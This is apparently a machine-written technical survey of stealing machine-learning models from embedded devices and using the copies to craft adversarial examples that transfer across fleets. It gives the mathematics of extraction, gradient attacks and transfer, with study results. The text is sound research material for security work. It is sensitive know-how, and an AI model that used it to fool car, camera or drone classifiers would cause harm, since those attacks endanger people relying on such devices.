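# Copying the AI models in deployed devices, and adversarial examples that transfer across a fleet

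## Embedded models, copying and adversarial examples

An embedded model is a trained machine-learning model that runs on the device that uses it, such as a car's driving computer, a drone, a security camera, a phone, or a microcontroller inside a doorbell. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in the device's memory, so anyone who buys or captures the device also has the model. An attacker can copy the model from one unit, either by reading out its weights or by training another model to imitate its answers, and then use the copy to design inputs that cause errors. Makers usually install the same model in many units, so an input that causes errors on the attacker's own device may also cause them on devices the attacker has never touched. All the devices in service that run the same model, or close versions of it, form a fleet.

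### Why every unit carries the same model

A developer normally trains such a model elsewhere, often on a large server, then compresses it and installs it on the device, where it runs without contact with the cloud. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this arrangement: faster responses, more privacy because the data stay on the device, and less network traffic. The drawbacks are tight limits on computing power, memory and energy, and more work to maintain the model once it is deployed.

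Song, Yan and Tan (2019) explain in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* that training takes considerable expertise and long tuning, so a manufacturer designs one model, installs it across the product line and leaves it unchanged until the next software upgrade. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind Your Boundaries* that a phone app vendor also cannot retrain a model for every download, and so sends every user the same file. Researchers have proposed giving each device a slightly different model, but using the same model on every device remains the norm.

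When a model runs behind a cloud service, the provider keeps the weights and the user sees only the replies. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the provider can monitor requests for suspicious patterns, add noise to the outputs, and restrict access. By contrast, the maker of a device that works offline has no central log of its inputs and no account to suspend.

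Embedded models are also slower to repair. A cloud provider can replace a faulty model once for all its users. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine learning on microcontrollers, reports that firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems. Cars and phones that accept over-the-air updates are easier to repair, but only the units that install the update benefit. An attacker can keep studying the faulty model for as long as it stays in service.

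### What counts as a copy

The target model is the one an attacker wants to copy or fool. Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of it, either by reading the weights out of the hardware or by reconstructing the model's behaviour from outside. Reconstruction relies on queries, each of which consists of giving the target one input and observing its output.

How much a query reveals depends on the form of the output. A doorbell that reports only "person" or "no person" gives a hard label, which is just the chosen class. A system that reports "person, 0.93" also gives a confidence score. An attacker can use the score to see whether a small change to the picture brought the model closer to changing its decision, which a hard label doesn't show. Huckelberry and colleagues assume hard labels in their experiments because microcontroller hardware rarely exposes anything more.

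The attacker's own stand-in for the target is a surrogate model. It may be a network trained on the target's answers, or a public model for the same task, obtained without a single query. There are two ways to grade it, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate them carefully. Write f(x) for the class the target assigns to input x, g(x) for the surrogate's class, and y for the correct class. Then, over some chosen distribution of inputs:

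accuracy of the surrogate = Pr[ g(x) = y ]

fidelity of the surrogate = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ]

Accuracy and fidelity are different goals whenever the target makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. In one of Huckelberry and colleagues' tests, the target was right on 84.3% of images and the surrogate on 84.4%, yet the two models agreed on only 83.8% of inputs. A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to cause errors cares more about fidelity, because inputs designed on a faithful surrogate are more likely to work on the target. However, researchers usually measure fidelity on ordinary images, so a high figure may not mean that the models agree on the deliberately altered images this attacker would use.

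Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker lacks it and can at most send queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a grey-box range in between, for instance where the attacker knows the structure but not the weights. Embedded models blur these categories, because someone who reads the weights out of one unit has white-box knowledge of every other unit with the same model, without having had access to them.

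Quantization, a form of compression, makes adversarial examples harder to design. It stores a model's numbers at low precision, often as 8-bit integers with 256 possible values instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. Some accelerator chips, including Google's Coral Edge TPU, run only quantized models. The standard methods for designing adversarial examples use the derivative of the model's response, but rounding makes that response change in steps, so the derivative is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. Huckelberry and colleagues got around this by computing the derivative on a surrogate model that they had not quantized.

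### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model errs. Take an image x whose correct class is y, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to get x′ = x + δ, and x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack has the stricter requirement that f(x′) = t for a particular wrong class t. The second condition keeps the change small by limiting ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, to at most ε.

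A common setting is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this setting lets an attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and people hardly notice it, even though the attacker may change every pixel.

Changes this small can still flip a decision because they add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum increases by ε·m·n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the sum increases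 by about 0.96. Random noise of the same strength shifts the sum far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel out.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, where θ stands for the weights. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. The attack holds θ fixed and raises the loss by adjusting x, in a single step:

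x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

One long step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into a standard test, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

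xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which replaces any value that differs from the original by more than ε with the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value of 120 that the gradient keeps increasing goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stays there. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

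Both formulas use the gradient, which requires the weights of some model, so a copy is useful to an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues write that extraction is often "not an end goal but a step toward other attacks".

The limit ε applies to attacks that can change every pixel. An attacker using a sticker can choose any colours inside it but cannot change the rest of the scene. Results at ε = 8/255 and results with printed patches therefore measure different abilities, and neither predicts the other.

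### From a copy to a physical effect

An attack on a fleet has four steps.

1. The attacker obtains the target model or approximates it with a surrogate.
2. The attacker crafts an input that makes this copy err.
3. The attacker presents the input to another device, whose model errs as well. Success here is called transfer.
4. The error changes what the machine does: a car fails to stop, or a camera raises no alarm.

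The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its four steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of these chances were 80%, the attack would succeed 41% of the time. The attacker can repeat the first two steps in private until they work, but the last two happen on somebody else's device, often in public, and may allow only one attempt.

Adversarial examples made on an accurate copy of a model do not always transfer well to the original. Huckelberry and colleagues built surrogates for two small image classifiers and reached similar fidelity on both, 83–84% on a task with ten classes of object and 79–82% on a task of detecting whether a person is in the picture. Adversarial inputs made on the surrogates cut the ten-class model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, but the person detector's only from 86.1% to 73.4%. The team suggests this is probably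 because an input must be changed more to reach the wrong class when there are only two. They mention stickers on licence plates as a threat, but their experiment fed the altered images in electronically, bypassing the camera, so it did not test physical attacks.

An attack can fool a car's object detector without changing how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often object detectors missed them. These were hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object, rather than appearing attacks, which make it detect an object that is not there. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated driving system with tracking, planning and braking. The best attack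 had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The reason is the distance at which the misses occurred. At 30 miles per hour the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one of the attacked signs was still detected in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it in time. The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector missed even the unaltered sign every time. Averaged the same way, the unaltered sign went undetected 66.4% of the time. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack has its intended effect, means little without the test that defines success and the failure rate without any attack.

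Stop-sign attacks can still be dangerous. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the relevant distances and the car's braking behaviour, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. Their simulator also dropped detections at random. If real misses occur in consecutive frames, which a tracker handles less well, the zero violation rate for the original attacks may understate the risk.

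### Who the attackers are

An attacker who owns a unit is in the strongest position, because they can send as many queries as the hardware can process without being monitored. What else an attacker can do with the device varies. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker with temporary access who can inject signals where the camera connects and watch an output pin, but who may not be able to read the firmware. A more capable owner can recover the model's weights. With phone apps, ordinary unpacking tools may be enough to extract them, so anyone who downloads the app is in the same position as a device owner.

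A remote user can send inputs to a model over a network and read the replies, but cannot open the machine it runs on. Users usually have this kind of access to cloud models, subject to the provider's monitoring and access limits. They have it to an embedded model only if the device exposes the model through an online interface.

A bystander can only place an object in view, such as a sticker on a sign or a pattern on a shirt. Bystanders cannot query the model, and they see only the machine's visible behaviour. The object has to work across changing distances, angles and light, on a camera they do not control. But they need no expertise if someone else supplies the design.

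One person can have several of these roles. In a fleet attack, the attacker is naturally both the owner of a purchased unit at home and a bystander in front of the victim's unit. Song and colleagues observe that an attacker with physical access to the victim's system would have more direct ways to do damage. The copied model matters because it removes the need for that access.

An attacker who owns a device can also study its defences. Security engineers generally assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that the enemy knows everything about a system except its secret key. The assumption is realistic for embedded models. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who compromises one device learns the defences of the others along with their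 model.

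## What theory says about copying a model and about transfer

A model is a function whose parameters the attacker doesn't know, and each query gives the attacker an equation in those parameters. Copying the model exactly means solving the equations. The number of queries needed depends on the kind of function and on how much of its output the attacker can see. A separate theory of transfer compares the input changes that two models are most sensitive to.

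### Solving for a model that reports its confidence

The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b, and converts the total to a confidence p between 0 and 1:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The conversion is reversible. The logarithm of the odds, p divided by 1 − p, gives back the total:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

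Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers can recover them all with three queries. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return confidences of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378, which correspond to log-odds of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. At (0, 0) the weights contribute nothing, so b is 0.5. Raising the first input to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, so the first weight is 2. Raising the second input to 1 instead subtracts 1, so the second weight is −1.

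Tramèr and colleagues extracted a set of such models with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. The number of queries needed does not depend on how much data the original was trained on. They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Its equations are nonlinear, so they solved them numerically, using the same kind of optimisation that trains a network. With 11,125 queries, five per unknown, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. With 1,112 queries, it agreed on 98.17%.

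Rounding the confidences gives the defender only limited protection. If the two-input model reported only two decimals, the attacker would receive 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 and compute w ≈ (1.95, −0.98) and b ≈ 0.49. All three values are about 2% too small, so the boundary between the classes barely moves. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. An 8-bit confidence has steps of about 0.004, so its precision falls between two and three decimals.

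### What hard labels leave undetermined

A hard label reveals only whether the total w·x + b is positive or negative. In the example, the three queries would return "yes", "yes" and "no", and countless models fit those answers.

The attacker can learn more by searching for the boundary, where the total is zero. The answer changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1). Halving that interval ten times, with one query each time, locates the crossing at (0, 0.5) to within a thousandth. A second search, from (0, 0) towards (−1, 0), finds a crossing at (−0.25, 0). The boundary of a logistic model with two inputs is a straight line, so these two points fix it:

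4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0

The attacker now knows the weights and the constant up to a common positive factor. No further query can determine that factor, because w = (2, −1) with b = 0.5 and w = (4, −2) with b = 1 give the same label for every input.

The unknown factor doesn't hinder an attacker who wants to cause errors. The size of the smallest change that flips the label is the distance from the input to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and the factor cancels out of it. The attacker does need more queries, about 20 instead of three in the example. For the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, a boundary search of this kind needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations from confidences.

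With more than two classes, a model computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. The labels then determine the model a little less fully than they do with two classes. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that adding the same linear function to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves all the labels unchanged.

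### How kinks reveal the weights of a neural network

Most image-recognition networks contain many layers of neurons, and a common design passes each neuron's total, z, through a function called ReLU. ReLU outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise, written max(z, 0). A neuron is active when its total is positive. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network behaves like a linear function. When one switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, producing a kink.

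Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to recover the weights from these kinks. They treated the problem like an attack on a cipher, with the weights as the secret key.

1. The attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs and measures the slope of the output at points along it. If the slope differs between two points, there is a kink between them, and repeated halving locates it.
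2. At the kink, the attacker measures the slope on both sides, for a small change in each input in turn. Only one neuron switches there. All the others contribute equally on both sides, so they drop out of the difference.
3. The differences are proportional to that neuron's weights.
4. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and repeat the procedure on the second layer.

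Suppose a neuron computes max(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, 0) and the rest of the network multiplies its output by 3. The point (−0.25, 0) lies on the neuron's kink. Crossing from the inactive to the active side changes the slope of the network's output by 6 in x₁ and by −3 in x₂, regardless of the other neurons. The neuron's weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1. If we take them to be 2 and −1, the constant must be 0.5, because the weighted sum plus the constant is zero at the kink.

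The attacker still doesn't know the common factor. Its size doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and constant and halving the weights that its output meets in the next layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But the attacker does need its sign, because a neuron with the opposite signs, max(−2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0), has its kink on the same line but is active on the other side. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues had to test every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 combinations, and a layer of 128 has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A shortcut exists for some networks whose layers become narrower, but most networks of practical interest are not of that type.

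Where the shortcut applied, Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, about three parts in a hundred million.

### Reaching deeper networks

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential search for signs. The work their attack requires grows as a fixed power of the network's size, rather than doubling with every added neuron. The method nudges the input so that one neuron's total is slightly above zero, then slightly below. ReLU blocks the change on the inactive side, so the side where the output moves more is usually the active one. They tested the attack on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons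 each and about 1.2 million parameters.

The experiment behind that figure started from weights that were already correct except for their signs, so the figure doesn't cover recovering those weights, which turned out to be the harder task. Foerster and colleagues implemented both weight and sign recovery in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) and could not get past the third layer.

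Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) identified two reasons in *Navigating the Deep*. Deep in a network, many neurons in the preceding layer output zero at any given kink, and a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on the output. The attack also wrongly assigned kinks from later layers to the layer it was working on. After fixing both problems, they carried out the first end-to-end extraction in polynomial time, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each.

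For the version trained on small colour photographs, the attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but the copy had all the weights it needed for only 73% of inputs. About 98% of the network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to extract, and a few missing weights in later layers spoil the output for the other 27% of inputs. On a network twice as wide, with 16 neurons per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer.

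These networks are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Camera models are usually convolutional, so they apply the same small filter across the whole image. A convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer, so the same mathematics applies. But convolutional networks often include other operations, such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists attacks from 2026 that recover convolutional networks with pooling from their raw outputs. It describes extraction as an open problem for networks with max pooling that return only labels. Networks built on smooth functions instead of ReLU have no kinks, so the method does not apply to them.

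### Recovering weights from labels alone

An attacker who sees only hard labels cannot measure slopes but can trace the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the highest score. The boundary is flat within any region where no neuron switches on or off, and it bends where a neuron switches. The attacker can learn about that neuron's weights from the boundary's directions on either side of the bend.

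The first attacks of this kind were too slow to be practical. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes one that needs a number of steps proportional to n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k layers. That is about 8 million steps for four neurons in one layer, and about 10³⁴ for ten. In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published a polynomial-time method. However, finding the sign of each neuron involves tracing the decision boundary from between 100 and 1,000 separate starting points. For trained networks, they had tested this step only with access to the network's internal values.

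The guarantee of polynomial time also has exceptions. A neuron that is active for almost every input rarely produces a bend, and Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single such neuron can stop the attack. Finding an input at which such a neuron switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Their own attack instead recovers the neuron's weights indirectly, from the combined effect of those weights and the next layer.

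The same team's 2026 attack is the first to recover trained deep networks from labels alone. It determines each neuron's sign from bends in the decision boundary that the attacker has already collected, by comparing the boundary's direction on each side of a bend with the neuron's weights. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes another polynomial-time method for the signs. Ito and colleagues tested their full attack on four classifiers of digits or clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. They recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures are not directly comparable with fidelity on ordinary images.

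The attacks took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries on networks with about 14,000 parameters. On a device that answers 100 queries a second, the shortest attack would take about 20 months and the longest 33 years. An owner with a faster chip, or with several identical units running in parallel, could reduce the time in proportion.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest network recovered in full | Queries |
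|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw output | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | About 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw output | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons, with gaps | About 930 million |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | About 106 billion |

All three attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers). This may be realistic for an embedded model, since makers often start from a public design. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove this assumption. The attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any numbers as input. Liu and colleagues searched values from -1,000 to 1,000, whereas a camera's interface accepts only a fixed range of pixel values.

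### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

The assumption of high precision fits embedded models worst. Carlini and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume 64-bit arithmetic, while many embedded models use only 8 bits. Even at 64 bits, small errors grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of about one part in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, enough to ruin the third unless the attacker refined the earlier results. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that such attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

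A rough calculation shows how rounding the output hinders the attacker. Suppose the output runs from 0 to 10 in 256 levels, about 0.04 apart. Rounding can shift each reading by half a level, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by a full level. To measure a slope of 6 to within 1%, the attacker needs the output to change by about 4, which means moving the input by about 0.65. If inputs run from 0 to 1, that is most of the range, and many other neurons will switch on or off along the way. If the device also rounds the values passed between layers, the straight segments between kinks become staircases.

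Low-precision weights could also make a model easier to copy. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so an attacker who estimates it roughly can round to the nearest permitted value and recover it exactly. The published query counts do not show which effect is stronger, because they come from networks with much more precise arithmetic.

Rounding gives little protection against the cruder approach of training a surrogate on the target's answers. Huckelberry and colleagues found that surrogates of 8-bit and full-precision targets had almost the same fidelity, because rounding changes few of the labels. There is a large gap in theory between exact recovery and imitation. Zhao and colleagues write that current frameworks cannot quantify the fundamental limits on extraction, so there is no formula for the minimum number of queries needed to make a copy of a given quality.

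### When an adversarial example transfers

An attacker who wants to cause errors may not need an exact copy of the model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists transfer as a measure separate from accuracy and fidelity.

Let m(x) be the target's score margin at input x, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The target is right as long as m is positive. Let g be the gradient of m, which points in the direction that raises the margin fastest, and let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's margin. The attacker can compute only ĝ, and so moves the input a distance ε directly against it:

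δ = −ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

For a small step, the target's margin changes by about g·δ. The product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them, so

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) − ε ‖g‖ cos θ

The example transfers when ε‖g‖cos θ is greater than m(x). With a margin m(x) of 0.5, a gradient g of length 2 and a step ε of 0.5, the largest possible drop is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so transfer requires cos θ above 0.5, or an angle θ of less than 60 degrees.

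*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of this rule that uses the loss instead of the margin. The length of g depends only on the target, and a target whose scores change steeply is easy to fool using any surrogate. The angle between g and ĝ depends on both models. The length of ĝ doesn't matter. Hard labels can't determine the overall scale of a linear model, but a surrogate with the wrong scale works as well as one with the right scale.

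An attack can still work when alignment is poor, but it needs a larger step. With cos θ = 0.1, the attacker in the example would need a step of 2.5 instead of the 0.25 that is enough with full knowledge of the target. Even a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance, because two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02 for images with 3,072 values.

Here ε is the straight-line length of the change. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the attacks described earlier, the attacker shifts every pixel by ε against the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The effect on the target then depends on how often the two models' gradients agree in sign. If all pixels have equal influence on the target and the signs agree on 60% of them, 60% of the shifts help the attack and 40% work against it, so it has 20% of the effect it would have on an exact copy.

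The rule also explains how a surrogate with perfect fidelity on ordinary images can still be a poor guide for an attacker. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the second is zero in all natural data. The target's margin is x₁ + 3x₂ and the surrogate's is x₁. They agree on every natural input, but the cosine between their gradients is only 0.32. At (0.5, 0), an attacker who knew the target could fool it with a step of 0.16, mostly along the second input. The surrogate's margin ignores that input, so an attacker relying on it needs a step of 0.5. Real images similarly occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so an attacker who queries the target only with real images learns little about its behaviour elsewhere.

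The derivation treats the margin as linear, so it becomes less reliable as the step grows. If the gradient can change by up to 2 for each unit of distance, the estimate for a step of 0.5 can be wrong by up to 0.25, which is half the margin in the example.

For identical copies cos θ is 1, but transfer between them does not depend on the approximation. The same function returns the same output for the same input, so an adversarial example that works on one unit works on every unit running the same software, provided exactly the same pixel values reach the model. The angle matters when the attacker has only an approximate surrogate, or when the victim's device runs a different version of the model. Defences that give each device a slightly different model are meant to widen this angle.

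### Why different models have similar weaknesses

The alignment rule takes the angle as given. Researchers disagree about why separately trained models should have gradients that point in similar directions.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues give a geometric explanation for transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They estimated how many independent directions lead from a given image to an error. For digit classifiers they found about 25, and different models shared a significant part of the space these directions span. The models' decision boundaries also lay close together. On this explanation, an attack should transfer more easily when the target has more such directions, because it is more likely to hit one.

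But chance alone would produce little overlap. In a space of 784 pixels, a direction in one random 25-dimensional subspace has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the nearest direction in another. So something must push the models towards the same subspace, and the geometric account does not identify it. The account also has exceptions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues constructed a variant of the digit images on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

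In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples work by altering faint patterns in images that people do not notice but that help to predict the class. They argued that any model trained for accuracy will tend to learn these patterns. To test this, they changed training images slightly so that a model assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but a new model trained only on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the faint changes must have carried real information about the classes.

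If this account is right, adversarial examples should transfer well between models that learn the same patterns from similar data, even if their architectures differ, and less well when the data or the learned patterns differ. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned more from the altered images were also easier to fool with transferred examples. But the account does not cover every adversarial example, because some seem to exploit errors specific to one model. In a 2019 reply titled *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fooled one model but did not transfer to others, and a new model trained on them learned nothing useful.

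Surrogates given mild adversarial training, in which the training images include slightly altered ones, produce examples that transfer better than those from ordinary surrogates, but transfer declines again as the training gets more intense. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), explains this as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, so its gradient stays valid over a longer step, but it also turns that gradient away from the target's. This explanation fits the alignment rule and its error term well. However, it covers only the choice of surrogate, while the other two accounts address where the alignment comes from.

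The accounts are partly compatible, because shared predictive patterns could create the shared subspace. They matter most for attacks across different products. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, two suppliers who train on similar road scenes may have similar weaknesses without sharing any code. None of the accounts gives a transfer rate for a particular pair of models, so finding one takes an experiment.

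### What the equations leave out

All these calculations assume that the attacker can deliver exactly x + δ to the target model. A bystander with a printed sticker cannot do that, because the model only receives the sticker's image through a camera. Suppose the attack alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by ε in a checkerboard pattern. If the camera or the resizing software averages each two-by-two block of pixels, the changes cancel completely, however well the gradients align. Printing, lighting and lens blur also distort perturbations.

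A pattern covers fewer pixels when it is farther away. An object that covers 100 by 100 pixels at 10 metres covers about 20 by 20 at 50 metres, or 4% as many. A perturbation that works by adding up small effects over many pixels then has far fewer pixels to use. The gradient also differs for each distance and angle, and a single pattern has to work for all of them.

The theory also concerns one decision on one image. A car or drone receives a stream of frames, and its tracking software may remember an object even when the detector misses it in several frames. Suppose the tracker drops an object only after ten consecutive misses, and the attack causes a miss in 80% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that a given run of ten frames are all misses is 11%. If the same conditions cause the misses, so that they cluster, the chance could be close to 80%. The alignment rule can't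 be used to choose between these figures.

The score margin also leaves out control factors such as speed and braking distance, which the outcome of Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulations depended on.

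## Laboratory experiments on copying a device by querying it

No formula predicts how many queries an attacker needs to train a useful imitation of a model, so researchers measure it by experiment. In most experiments, they copy image classifiers running on ordinary computers. A few experiments use the small boards found in doorbells and sensors, or the software that steers a car.

### The first substitutes

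The method began with online services. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues sent images to classifiers hosted by other companies, trained their own network on the labels that came back, and used that network to design adversarial examples. They started with a small set of images, then altered those images in the directions to which their own network was most sensitive and sent the results as further queries. Oliynyk and colleagues credit this group with being the first to use a stolen model to design adversarial examples.

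Two later methods, Copycat CNN (Correia-Silva et al., 2018) and Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), can train a surrogate on images unrelated to the target's task. Copycat CNN needs only hard labels, so it suits a device that reports nothing else.

### The training loop

1. The attacker collects N images, x₁ to x_N. They need no labels.
2. The attacker sends each image to the target and records the answer, f(xᵢ).
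3. The attacker picks a network to serve as the surrogate, often one with weights already trained on a large public image collection.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate on the pairs (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), just as a developer would train it on labels written by people.
5. The attacker checks how often the two models agree on images kept out of the training, and sends more queries if the agreement is too low.

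Let q_c(x) be the probability that the surrogate assigns to class c. With hard labels, the usual loss for one image is

−ln q_f(x)(x),

the negative logarithm of the probability given to the class that the target chose. With confidence scores p_c(x), the attacker can instead use

Σ_c p_c(x) ln( p_c(x) / q_c(x) ),

which is zero only when the surrogate reproduces every score.

Suppose a doorbell's model gives "person" a confidence of 0.55, and the surrogate gives it 0.99. The hard-label loss is 0.01, so training on this example barely changes the surrogate. The loss based on scores is 1.39, because the surrogate is much more confident than the target. This difference matters to an attacker because the target's score puts the input near the decision boundary, the region that adversarial examples exploit. Oliynyk and colleagues report that attacks using scores generally do better than attacks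 using labels, and that giving the surrogate the same architecture as the target raises transfer.

The attacker can also choose later queries based on earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the total number of queries, since the attacker learns more about the target from some images than from others.

### Choosing the query images

The best query images are the maker's own training images, or others from the same source. An attacker without them can photograph similar scenes, such as front doors for a doorbell camera, or use unrelated pictures. The query images also determine which part of the target's behaviour the surrogate learns, so a surrogate trained on daylight scenes may poorly predict how the target behaves at night.

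Data-free attacks train the surrogate without real images. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce artificial images that are informative about the target. The name "data-free" is not entirely accurate, because some of these attacks first train the generator on real images or download a pretrained one.

Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, but data-free attacks, which query the target with artificial images, usually needed millions, at least 100 for every image in the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, a common test set with 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, that means at least 5 million queries. A device that processes 30 images a second would need 46 hours to answer them. One attack that used plain noise as its queries worked against classifiers of handwritten digits but failed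 on CIFAR-10.

### A test on microcontroller boards

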